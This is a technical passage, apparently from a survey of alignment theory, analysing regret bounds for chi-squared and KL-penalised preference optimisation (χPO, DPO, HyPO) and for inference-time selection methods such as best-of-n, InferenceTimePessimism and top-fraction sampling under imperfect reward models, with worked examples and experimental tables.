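The limit depends on the coverage of the comparison policy. An algorithm that simply maximises the proxy reward can do much worse, because its regret also includes the error on its own responses, and maximisation favours responses that the proxy overrates. Pessimism avoids this by valuing a policy at the lowest true reward consistent with the known error. It therefore prefers responses whose quality the data support. By the Cauchy-Schwarz bound, the true reward of $\pi$ is at least $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi)}$. Let $\hat\pi$ maximise this lower estimate. For any comparison policy $\pi'$,

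$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r^*] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r] - \varepsilon\sqrt{C(\hat\pi)} \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\hat r] - \varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi')} \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r^*] - 2\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi')}.$$

The guarantee no longer depends on the coverage of $\hat\pi$ itself. In the numerical example, the regret is at most 0.4 against any policy with $C = 100$, and at most 0.04 against the reference model, whose coverage coefficient is 1. The guarantee is within a factor of eight of the lower bound.

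A chi-squared penalty implements the same idea in a form that is easier to optimise. For every $\beta > 0$,

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C} \le \frac{\beta}{2}\,C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta},$$

so subtracting $\beta C/2$ from the proxy reward gives a lower estimate of the true reward, up to a constant. The chi-squared divergence is $C - 1$, so this is a chi-squared penalty of strength $\beta/2$. The argument above then bounds the regret by

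$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi')} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,C(\pi') + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

The second term is the loss from too much caution, and the third is the loss from too little. Setting $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt{C(\pi')}$ gives $2\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi')}$ again. A KL penalty also gives a lower estimate, but this requires a bound on the exponential moment of the error.

### Probability that grows linearly with reward

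To find the optimal policy, we maximise $\sum_y \pi(y)r(y) - \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_y \pi(y)^2/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over policies whose probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative for each response equal to a common constant $\lambda$ gives $r(y) - \beta\,\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) = \lambda$. Probabilities cannot be negative, so

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

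where $\lambda$ makes the total one. Above the cutoff $\lambda$, the probability ratio grows linearly with reward, and no response can become more than $1 + (r_{\max} - r_{\min})/\beta$ times as likely. Under a KL penalty, the corresponding limit is $e^{(r_{\max} - r_{\min})/\beta}$.

At $\beta = 1$, the chi-squared optimum makes the one-in-a-million overrated response 21 times as likely, so the policy gives it in about 2 of every 100,000 answers. Under the KL penalty, the policy gives it 99.8% of the time. The chi-squared penalty would limit the response just as much if its score of 20 were correct. This is the drawback of the guarantee, and it is why the regret bound weakens against policies that rely on responses the reference model rarely gives.

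### χPO: a small change to the DPO loss

Huang, Zhan and colleagues build the chi-squared penalty into DPO, which depends on reading each response's reward off its probability ratio. The chi-squared optimum doesn't allow this, since every response below the cutoff has probability zero. They therefore add a KL penalty, which keeps all probabilities positive. Under the combined penalty, $\beta$ times the sum of the KL divergence and half the chi-squared divergence, the optimum satisfies

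$$r(y) = \beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right) + \text{constant}, \qquad \phi(z) = z + \log z.$$

When the ratio $z$ is large, the $z$ term dominates and the policy behaves as it would under a chi-squared penalty. When the ratio is small, $\log z$ dominates and the policy behaves as it would under a KL penalty. The new method, χPO, replaces $\log z$ with $\phi(z)$ in the DPO loss. It also clips the difference between the two implicit rewards to twice the assumed range of the true reward.

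The table shows the three optima for the earlier example with rewards 0, 1 and 3 and reference probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05.

| Penalty | $\beta$ | Poor | Fair | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 1 | 0.294 | 0.285 | 0.421 |
| Half chi-squared | 1 | 0.420 | 0.400 | 0.180 |
| Both (χPO) | 1 | 0.549 | 0.322 | 0.129 |
| KL | 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| Half chi-squared | 0.25 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
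| Both (χPO) | 0.25 | 0.124 | 0.460 | 0.416 |

The reward here is correct, so the caution only lowers the expected reward at a given $\beta$.

The main theorem of Huang, Zhan and colleagues has the same three terms as the bound above. With high probability and up to constant factors, the regret of χPO is at most

$$\sqrt{C(\pi')\,\varepsilon^2} + \beta\,C(\pi') + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}$$

against every comparison policy $\pi'$ at once. Here $\varepsilon^2$ is a bound on the mean squared error of the implicit reward differences between pairs of reference responses, and it shrinks in proportion to one over the number of comparisons. Besides Bradley-Terry preferences and a policy class that contains the optimum, the theorem assumes a limit on the implicit reward differences of every policy in the class. The proof uses the fact that a policy trained with χPO is exactly optimal, under the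 combined penalty, for its own implicit reward, so it inherits the pessimism.

The best $\beta$ depends on the comparison policy's coverage $C$, which developers don't know. Setting $\beta$ proportional to $\varepsilon$ doesn't require knowing it, but the regret then grows with $C$ instead of $\sqrt{C}$, which is ten times worse at $C = 100$. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that a better $\beta$ exists for some policy classes, but they do not know how to find it from data.

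The guarantee also assumes that a reward function can explain the preferences. Without that assumption, the natural goal is a policy that no rival beats, as in the Nash methods of the previous section. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that good coverage of such a policy is not enough to learn it. In their example, the reference model produces each response at least half as often as an unbeaten policy does, and only two preference models are possible. Whatever the algorithm and however much data it has, the best rival beats the learned policy at least 53% of the time on average under one of the two preference models. Knowing that a policy is unbeaten requires information about its rivals, including poorly covered ones. An iterative version of χPO still has a guarantee if, against any policy, some well-covered rival does nearly as well as the best rival.

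### A case where no β rescues the KL penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues also construct a problem in which the KL penalty fails at every $\beta$. The learner has a dataset of $n$ comparisons between responses from the reference model. On the first of two prompts, the reference model gives a safe response with probability ½, and that response has reward ½. Two rare responses each have probability $1/(2n)$; one has reward 1 and the other has reward 0. The remaining response has reward 0. The learner knows all of this except which rare response has reward 1.

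With probability at least 0.06, no comparison includes either rare response, so the data fit both possibilities equally well. Suppose the learner then picks the wrong one. If $\beta \le 1/(2\log n)$, a policy trained under a KL penalty makes the bad rare response at least as likely as the safe one, and its regret against always giving the safe response stays above a constant however large $n$ is. On this prompt alone, a larger $\beta$ would solve most of the problem.

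The second prompt rules that out. There, one response has a reward of $\log 2/(2\log n)$, the others have 0, and the reference model gives the best response with probability $1/2$. If $\beta$ is at least $1/(2\log n)$, the KL-penalised policy gives that response with probability at most $2/3$. The regret over both prompts is then at least of order $1/\log n$, whereas χPO with $\beta = 1/\sqrt{n}$ has regret of about $1/\sqrt{n}$.

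The difference is modest until $n$ is large. With 1,000 comparisons, the exact policies have an average regret of 0.025 with the KL penalty and the best $\beta$, and 0.010 with χPO and $\beta = 1/\sqrt{n}$. With a million comparisons, average regret falls to 0.006 and 0.00006, respectively. These calculations assume the unlucky dataset and the wrong choice between two equally good fits, so they describe a worst case. In this construction, DPO is equivalent to fitting a reward and then solving the KL-penalised problem exactly, so two-stage training fails in the same way.

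### Experiments with χPO

Huang, Zhan and colleagues compared χPO with DPO by training Pythia-1B to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset. The table gives win rates with standard errors over three random seeds. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| $\beta$ | Epochs | χPO win rate (%) | DPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
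| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

χPO and DPO performed about equally in the standard setting of one epoch at $\beta = 0.05$. χPO was far more robust to longer training and a smaller $\beta$, but its best result was not clearly better than DPO's. Comparing the methods at equal $\beta$ also gives χPO an advantage, because its stronger penalty kept the policy closer to the reference model.

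The experiment used a different method from the theorem. Large probability ratios made training unstable, so the researchers replaced $\phi(z)$ with $z^\alpha + \gamma\log z$, with some clipping, and tried two values each of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. The settings they list appear to use $\alpha = \tfrac14$ in five of the six cases, which gives a penalty between KL and chi-squared. They report that such penalties have similar guarantees with slower rates, but do not write out the proof. The results support penalising large ratios more heavily than KL does, but are weaker evidence for the chi-squared penalty in particular.

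### The supervised fine-tuning loss as pessimism

Another way to be pessimistic is to let an adversary choose the reward. As Huang, Zhan and colleagues describe it, the approach of Liu and colleagues (2024) starts from

$$\max_\pi \min_r \Big\{\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big) + L(r)\Big\},$$

where $L(r)$ is the Bradley-Terry loss of the reward on the comparisons and $\alpha$ sets the degree of pessimism. The adversary looks for a reward that fits the data well and makes the policy look bad.

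This is hard to optimise for a language model, but swapping the maximum and minimum simplifies it. For a fixed reward, the best policy is then the tilted distribution $\pi_r$, and the bracket multiplied by $\alpha$ becomes $\beta\log Z - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]$. By the formula for the tilted distribution, this equals $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})]$. Dropping the part that doesn't depend on the policy leaves

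$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) - \alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log \pi(y)].$$

The extra term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on responses from the reference model.

The supervised term helps in the earlier case where labelers never see the fair response and many policies minimise the DPO loss. Of these policies, the term with a very small weight selects the one with probabilities 0.308, 0.250 and 0.442, close to the true optimum of 0.294, 0.285 and 0.421.

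Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee for the original max-min problem in terms of the comparison policy's coverage. To extend it to the simple loss, they need to swap the max and min, which they prove is valid when the class of rewards is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of two of its members. Classes of neural networks are not generally convex. In the two-prompt construction, the two candidate rewards have the same supervised loss, so the extra term cannot separate them and DPO fails as before.

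The supervised term would work in that example if the reward class were convex, because the class would then contain the average of the two rewards. This average fits the data equally well and has a lower supervised loss, and its optimal policy gives the safe response to the first prompt about 99.8% of the time at $n = 1{,}000$ and small $\beta$. The counterexample therefore relies on a class that contains exactly two rewards. It disproves a general guarantee for the supervised term, but the term may still help in practice because a large network can represent many rewards between two extremes.

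### Covering every policy or only nearby ones

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song and colleagues) compares two requirements on the reference model. Global coverage requires $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \le C_{\text{glo}}$ for every policy and response. Local coverage requires the ratio to be at most $C_\kappa$, but only for policies within $\kappa$ nats of the reference model. Both limit the largest ratio, whereas $C$ is an average of the ratios.

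Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage, even if its implicit reward is accurate on the reference model's responses. Suppose the reference model can give only two of three possible responses, and the policy's implicit reward is too low by 0.02 on both. At $\beta = 0.1$, both responses are $e^{-0.2}$ times as likely as in the true optimum. The remaining 18% of the probability goes to the third response, and the KL divergence is infinite because the reference model never gives that response. The previous section gave their similar result for IPO. With global coverage, DPO's shortfall on the penalised objective is at most a constant times $C_{\text{glo}}\,\varepsilon$.

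For two-stage training, which samples from the current model to compute the penalty, they assume that the learned reward lies between $-R$ and $R$. The trained policy scores at least as well as the reference model on the penalised objective, so its penalty can't exceed its gain in reward, and

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R}{\beta}.$$

Local coverage within this distance is therefore enough, and the shortfall is at most a constant times $C_\kappa\,\varepsilon$ with $\kappa = 2R/\beta$. The reward must be bounded, because two-stage training would fail on the same example if the learned reward of the third response could grow without limit. Song and colleagues argue that developers routinely clip or normalise explicit rewards, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no such limit.

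The separation is clearest when the reference model gives some responses probability zero. Language models rarely do this, and when every response has positive probability, the local constant can be almost as large as the global one. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the distance limit is 20 nats. A policy within that limit can give a response 4% of the time even if its reference probability is $e^{-500}$, so for that response the local constant is only 25 times smaller than the global one. The exact two-stage optimum has a much smaller limit of $e^{2R/\beta}$, or about 485 million, which follows directly from the bounded reward. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the local constant can be exponentially large, and they conjecture that a KL penalty cannot give a meaningful guarantee from the coverage of one comparison policy alone. The two-prompt construction supports this conjecture.

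Song and colleagues also propose a hybrid method, HyPO, which keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty estimated from the current model's own unlabeled responses. On Reddit summaries, HyPO raised a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 42.2% to 46.4% and reduced its KL divergence from 44.9 to 27.1 nats. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5% and the KL divergence fell from 69.0 to 49.0 nats. They note that PPO's reported win rates are still higher.

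In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply local coverage to a method that doesn't differentiate a preference loss. The method makes small random changes to the model's weights and records whether each change makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. It then combines these yes-or-no results into an update. The version they analyse rejects any update that would take the model more than $\tau$ nats from the reference model. They prove that the shortfall against the best policy within $\tau$ nats is at most $C_\tau$ times the root mean squared error of the policy's implicit reward differences.

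That theorem does not show that training makes the error small. Chen and colleagues also state that it does not apply to their practical algorithm. The algorithm divides each log ratio by the response length and takes smaller steps as the average rises, but it does not enforce a limit. They stress that the KL limit does not imply coverage, which must be assumed separately.

### Measuring coverage in a real model

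Anyone with access to both models' probabilities can estimate the KL divergence by sampling responses from the trained policy and averaging $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Averaging the ratio itself estimates $C$, but rare responses can dominate that average. If a policy produces a response with probability 0.001 and the ratio for that response is $e^{30}$, it adds 0.03 nats to the KL divergence and about 10 billion to $C$. A sample of 500 responses would miss this response 61% of the time.

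The KL divergence gives a lower limit on $C$. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so $C \ge e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. At the 27.1 nats of the smaller HyPO model, $C$ is at least $5 \times 10^{11}$, and with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ the Cauchy-Schwarz bound on the reward error is more than 14,000. At DPO's 44.9 nats, the bound is above 100 million. These policies may still have small reward errors, but coverage of whole responses cannot show that they do.

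For χPO, the coverage that matters is that of the comparison policy, which is usually hypothetical except on tasks with checkable answers. If the reference model solves such a task with probability $p$, the policy that gives only the model's correct answers, in the same proportions, makes each of them $1/p$ times as likely as the reference model does, so $C = 1/p$. A success rate of 1% means $C = 100$, as in the example of the lower bound. If 1,000 samples contain no correct answer, we can say with 95% confidence only that $C$ is above about 330. Over many prompts, $C$ is the average of $1/p$, so the hardest problems dominate it.

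Sampling cannot give an upper bound on $C_{\text{glo}}$ or $C_\kappa$, because both are maxima over all responses and over policies that nobody has trained. A numerical guarantee would also require $\varepsilon^2$, and measuring that requires the true reward on a sample of the reference model's responses.

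## Choosing among samples with an imperfect reward model

Best-of-$n$ can exploit errors in the reward model just as training can. Suppose that 1% of the reference model's responses to a prompt are good, with a true reward of 1, and the rest are worthless, with a true reward of 0. The reward model scores them all correctly except for a group of worthless responses, which it scores 2. This group makes up 0.01% of the reference model's responses. Best-of-$n$ returns a good response when its samples include at least one good response and no overrated one, which has probability $0.9999^n - 0.9899^n$.

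| $n$ | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.098 | 0.096 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 460 | 1.04 | 0.946 |
| 10,000 | 1.63 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 2.00 | 0.00005 |

Drawing more samples raises the chance of including a good response, but also of including one that the reward model overrates. In this example, the true reward peaks at $n = 460$ samples and then falls almost to zero, while the proxy reward keeps rising.

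### A regret bound with two opposing terms

Huang, Block and colleagues turn these two effects into a regret bound. Let $\varepsilon^2$ again be the reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's responses, and let $C$ be the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy. Rewards lie between 0 and $R$. If $n$ is at least a constant times $C\log(R/\varepsilon)$, the regret of best-of-$n$ is at most a constant times

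$$\frac{R\,C\,\log(R/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The second term comes from responses that the reward model overrates. Best-of-$n$ makes no response more than $n$ times as likely as the reference model does, so its own coverage coefficient is at most $n$. The Cauchy-Schwarz bound of the previous section then implies that the reward model overrates best-of-$n$'s responses by at most $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$ on average.

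The first term accounts for the reward lost by missing good responses. If we knew the comparison policy $\pi'$, we could imitate it by drawing $n$ reference responses and accepting each with probability proportional to $\pi'/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with the ratio capped at $M$. The cap affects at most a fraction $C/M$ of the probability under $\pi'$, and the chance of accepting nothing is about $e^{-n/M}$. Best-of-$n$ picks the highest-scoring of the same samples, so its proxy reward is at least as high as the imitation's. Setting $M = n/\log(R/\varepsilon)$ gives the first term.

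The sum is smallest when $n$ is about $(R\,C\log(R/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, and the regret is then at most of order

$$\big(R\,C\,\varepsilon^2\log(R/\varepsilon)\big)^{1/3}.$$

This bound for best-of-n shrinks as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the best achievable guarantee for any algorithm, from the previous section, shrinks as $\varepsilon$. Making the reward model's error a thousand times smaller reduces the best-of-n bound by a factor of only about a hundred. With $R = 1$, $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is 0.11 at $n = 100$, 0.04 at $n = 740$ and 0.10 at $n = 10{,}000$. The best achievable guarantee is 0.003.

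### Whether a better choice of n would help

A sharper proof could not improve the exponent. Huang, Block and colleagues construct problems with a nearly constant $C$ in which the regret of best-of-$n$ is at least of order $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$. They also show that any algorithm with fewer than about $1/\varepsilon$ samples can have a regret of order $1/n$, because its samples may include too few good responses. The first bound grows with $n$ and the second shrinks, and they are equal at $n = \varepsilon^{-2/3}$, where both are $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. For every $n$ there is therefore a problem in which best-of-$n$ has a regret of at least that order, up to logarithms.

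The problem in this theorem can depend on $n$. The result rules out any method that sets $n$ from $C$ and $\varepsilon$ alone, but a developer who can measure the true reward on the actual task may find an $n$ that does better. In the opening example, $C = 100$ for the policy that gives only good responses and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, so $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon = 0.2$, but the regret at $n = 460$ is 0.054.

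Best-of-n also has a better guarantee if the comparison policy makes no response more than $C_\infty$ times as likely as the reference model does. The first term then becomes $R\,e^{-n/C_\infty}$, which falls much faster than $1/n$. With $n$ near $C_\infty\log(R/\varepsilon)$, the regret is at most of order $\sqrt{C_\infty\,\varepsilon^2\log(R/\varepsilon)}$. $C_\infty$ can be far larger than $C$, but the two are equal on tasks where answers are either right or wrong. There, the comparison policy keeps only the reference model's right answers, which makes them all more likely by the same factor. Best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is therefore nearly optimal on such tasks.

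### Pessimism by rejection sampling

In best-of-n, the number of samples, $n$, determines both how thoroughly the method searches and how heavily it relies on the reward model. Huang, Block and colleagues' InferenceTimePessimism algorithm separates the two. It samples from the chi-squared optimum of the previous section, in which each response's probability ratio is $\max\{0, (\hat r - \lambda)/\beta\}$, without training a model. The developer sets the reliance on the reward model through $\beta$, and can make $n$ as large as the computing budget allows.

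The algorithm first estimates the cutoff $\lambda$, which makes the probabilities sum to one. It draws $n$ responses from the reference model, scores them, and finds the value $\hat\lambda$ at which the average of $\max\{0, (\hat r - \hat\lambda)/\beta\}$ over the sample equals 1. This takes one pass over the sorted scores, because the equation is linear once we know which scores lie above the cutoff. For example, if five responses score 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and $\beta = 0.2$, the cutoff is 0.433 and the weights are 0, 0, 0.33, 1.83 and 2.83, which average 1.

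The second step is rejection sampling. The algorithm draws new responses one at a time and accepts each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, $(R - \hat\lambda)/\beta$. In the example $R = 1$, so it always accepts a response that scores 1. It accepts a score of 0.8 with probability 0.65 and a score of 0.5 with probability 0.12, and it always rejects the two lowest scores. It returns the first response it accepts. If it accepts none of the $n$, it returns one more sample from the reference model without checking its score.

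Rejection sampling from the chi-squared optimum needs only about $R/\beta$ samples, up to a logarithmic factor, because its probability ratios to the reference model stay below about $R/\beta$. Rejection sampling from the KL optimum can require $e^{R/\beta}$ samples. At $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, $R/\beta$ is 20 and $e^{R/\beta}$ is about 485 million.

With enough samples, the regret has the same three-term bound as χPO's, the training method based on the same penalty. Setting $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$ again gives regret of order $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, the best achievable, and takes about $R\sqrt{C}/\varepsilon$ samples. No algorithm can reach that order in every problem with fewer than about $1/\varepsilon$ samples.

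The bound does not depend on $n$, so once $n$ is large enough for a given $\beta$, drawing more samples cannot push the regret above it. The bound for best-of-n grows without limit as $n$ increases. Huang, Block and colleagues call this property of the first bound scaling-monotonicity, but they note that regret that starts below the bound can still rise as $n$ grows.

The value of $\beta$ determines the guaranteed level. In the opening example with unlimited samples, the algorithm returns a good response 94% of the time at $\beta = 0.002$ and 98% of the time at $\beta = 0.0102$. At $\beta = 0.0001$ it always returns an overrated one, and the bound is too large to guarantee anything. Developers rarely know $C$ or $\varepsilon$, so they still have to tune $\beta$.

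### Tests on mathematics and science questions

Huang, Block and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MATH (harder mathematics problems) and the college mathematics and chemistry questions of MMLU. For each question, they drew about 20,000 responses from each reference model and ran both methods on random subsets of those responses. The true reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The proxy scores came from four reward models, ranging in size from OASST (1.4 billion parameters) to ArmoRM (based on an 8-billion-parameter model).

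The table shows the percentage change in GSM8K accuracy relative to the reference model, with standard errors. Best-of-n used 8,192 samples, and InferenceTimePessimism used the best $\beta$ for each case.

| Reference model | OASST, pessimism | OASST, best-of-n | ArmoRM, pessimism | ArmoRM, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.9 ± 0.9 | −5.6 ± 1.1 | 12.4 ± 0.9 | 13.1 ± 1.0 |
| Phi-3-Small | 0.3 ± 0.9 | −3.1 ± 1.2 | 4.8 ± 0.8 | 5.9 ± 0.9 |
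| Mistral-7B | 4.2 ± 1.8 | −12.1 ± 2.0 | 53.2 ± 1.8 | 63.7 ± 1.8 |
| Llama-3-3B | 5.2 ± 1.3 | −4.4 ± 1.9 | 29.7 ± 1.2 | 30.5 ± 1.4 |

With OASST, selecting the best of 8,192 responses was worse than picking one at random, and pessimism prevented the loss. With ArmoRM, best-of-$n$ beat pessimism for all four models, most clearly for Mistral-7B. On one GSM8K question that the researchers examined in detail, the highest-scoring wrong answer had a lower ArmoRM score than the highest-scoring right one, so best-of-$n$ would always select a right answer if $n$ were large enough, and pessimism could only reduce accuracy.

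Results on the other tasks were similar. Across all 44 combinations of task, reference model and reward model, pessimism had the higher average in 28, best-of-n had the higher average in 15, and one was a tie. Many of the differences were within statistical error. On MATH with Mistral-7B, using OASST as the reward model raised accuracy by 10% with pessimism but lowered it by 20% with best-of-n. Using ArmoRM raised accuracy by 91% with pessimism and 102% with best-of-n. A small trial on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, was too noisy to show which method was better.

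The comparison gives InferenceTimePessimism an advantage, because the researchers tuned $\beta$ but fixed $n$ at a large value. They report that best-of-n performs about as well when $n$ is also well tuned. The theory predicts this for right-or-wrong rewards, which all three main tasks use. The experiments therefore confirm that pessimism protects against too large an $n$, but they do not test the prediction that it can outperform best-of-n with the best $n$. As $n$ increased, the accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism rose almost steadily. It dipped slightly at small $\beta$, where the algorithm often accepted none of the samples and the implementation fell back on best-of-n.

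### Measuring success by win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n. They measure regret in win rate against the reference model instead of expected reward. They measure the reward model's error by the pairwise error $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, which is the probability that the reward model and the true reward disagree about which of two responses sampled at random from the reference model is better. If only one of the two rewards has a tie, the pair counts as half an error.

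They argue that this fits practice better, because developers train most reward models on comparisons and never observe a numerical true reward. Multiplying all the scores by ten changes the mean squared error but not the pairwise error or the response that best-of-n selects. In the opening example, raising the overrated group's score from 2 to 20 would multiply the mean squared error by a hundred but leave the pairwise error at about 0.0001.

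Instead of the coverage coefficient, Sriraman and Block use the part of the comparison policy that lies above $M$ times the reference model:

$$\mathcal{E}_M = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\pi'(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - M\right\}\right].$$

This is the smallest share of $\pi'$ that a policy can fail to match if it makes no response more than $M$ times as likely as the reference model does. In the example, the policy that gives only good responses has $\mathcal{E}_{50} = 0.5$ and $\mathcal{E}_{100} = 0$.

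They prove that the win-rate regret of best-of-$n$ is at most a constant times

$$n\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}) + \mathcal{E}_{M}, \qquad M = \frac{n}{\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})}.$$

The first term grows with $n$ because best-of-$n$ can make a wrongly ordered pair up to $n$ times as likely to affect the result. The second falls with $n$ for the same reason as in the earlier bound. A matching theorem shows that for every algorithm there is a problem on which its regret is at least of order $\min_M\{M\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + \mathcal{E}_M\}$. Best-of-$n$ with a well-tuned $n$ therefore has the best possible guarantee up to a logarithmic factor. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}}$, where $C$ is the coverage coefficient, again up to a logarithmic factor. Sriraman and Block also show that some problems require about $M$ samples even with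 a perfect reward model, so best-of-$n$ does not waste computation.

Many evaluations measure the win rate against another model, such as GPT-4, rather than against the reference model. The guarantee extends to this case if no response is more than $L$ times as likely under the other model as under the reference model, but the error term grows by a factor of $L$. If the other model is much stronger, $L$ may be so large that the bound is useless.

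### Drawing at random from the top fraction

Even under this measure, too large an $n$ hurts best-of-n. As a remedy, Sriraman and Block propose drawing $n$ responses and returning one chosen at random from the $\lceil n/M \rceil$ with the highest scores, where $M$ is a separate setting. With $M = 100$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the method picks one of the top 100. When $n$ is at most $M$, it is the same as best-of-n.

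The optimal policy maximises the proxy reward minus $R\,\mathcal{E}_M(\pi)$, where $\mathcal{E}_M(\pi)$ measures how far the policy's response probabilities exceed a cap of $M$ times those of the reference model. The penalty for exceeding the cap is at least as large as any reward gained by doing so, so an optimal policy can stay within it. It does best by making the top-scoring $1/M$ of responses $M$ times as likely and never producing the rest. This is the reference model restricted to responses above a score threshold, which is also the policy behind the rewind-and-repeat method of Beirami and colleagues.

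The win-rate regret is at most a constant times

$$\mathcal{E}_M + M\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + \frac{1}{n}.$$

More samples always lower this bound. If the opponent is another model, the last term becomes $\sqrt{M/n}$, which shrinks more slowly. The developer still has to choose $M$, and Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice where protection against a large $n$ isn't needed. Their paper is theoretical, so it does not show how the method compares on real models.

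They also prove that the chi-squared optimum can have a win-rate regret arbitrarily many times that of top-fraction sampling, even with the best $\beta$. Suppose we raise the overrated group's score in the opening example from 2 to 20. With the best $\beta$, the chi-squared policy then returns an overrated response 17% of the time instead of 2%, because its probabilities grow with the size of the score. Top-fraction sampling with $M = 99$ does so 1% of the time in both cases.

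### Why the two analyses are compatible

Suppose one response in 10,000 has a true reward of 100, 1% have a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. A policy whose responses always have a reward of 1 wins 99.5% of comparisons with the reference model, while one whose responses always have a reward of 100 wins 99.995%. The two policies differ by 0.005 in win rate and 99 in expected reward. Best-of-n looks bad in the first analysis because of rare responses that greatly affect expected reward but barely affect the win rate.

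A reward model can have a small pairwise error and a large mean squared error, or the reverse. A model that ranks responses correctly but has the wrong scale has zero pairwise error, but its mean squared error can be any size. If most responses have almost equal true rewards, tiny errors can change their order, so the pairwise error can be large even when the mean squared error is close to zero. Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error does not bound regret in expected reward, because the few wrongly ordered responses may differ in true reward by any amount.

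When every answer is either right or wrong, win rate against the reference model is a rescaled expected reward, and both analyses conclude that a well-tuned best-of-n is nearly optimal. Win rate is a sensible goal for a chat assistant whose developers have only comparisons between responses. It is a poor measure when some failures are much worse than others, because a slightly clumsy answer and a dangerous one can each count as one loss. Expected reward with squared error is more suitable in that case, provided the scores measure real differences in harm or benefit.

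### Softening the choice

Randomising the selection can also limit the effect of reward errors. Soft best-of-n draws $n$ responses and returns response $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\hat r_i/\beta}$. It becomes ordinary best-of-n as $\beta$ approaches zero, and chooses almost uniformly among the $n$ responses when $\beta$ is very large. With unlimited samples, it draws from the tilted distribution, which is the optimum of the KL-penalised problem.

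Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, analyse it after replacing each score by its rank among the reference model's responses, from 0 to 1. They prove that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \log\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)e^{-1/\beta}}.$$

This bound never exceeds $1/\beta$, however large $n$ is. At $\beta = 0.2$, it is 4.1 nats for $n = 100$ and 5 nats for unlimited samples. The method can multiply a response's probability by at most the fraction inside the logarithm, because the other $n-1$ samples have ranks of at least zero. By the Cauchy-Schwarz bound, the reward model then overrates the method's responses by at most $e^{1/(2\beta)}\varepsilon$ on average, where $\varepsilon$ is now the root mean squared error in rank. At $\beta = 0.2$, this is about $12\varepsilon$ for any number of samples.

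Their own error measure is stricter than mean squared error:

$$\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{(r^*(y) - \hat r(y))^2/\beta}\right].$$

The error measure is close to the mean squared error when $\beta$ is large, and approaches the square of the largest error on any response as $\beta$ approaches zero. Because it uses ranks, a reward model that orders the responses correctly has no error, as in the win-rate analysis. Aminian and colleagues conclude from their regret bounds and experiments that softening reduces overoptimisation, especially when the reward model is poor.

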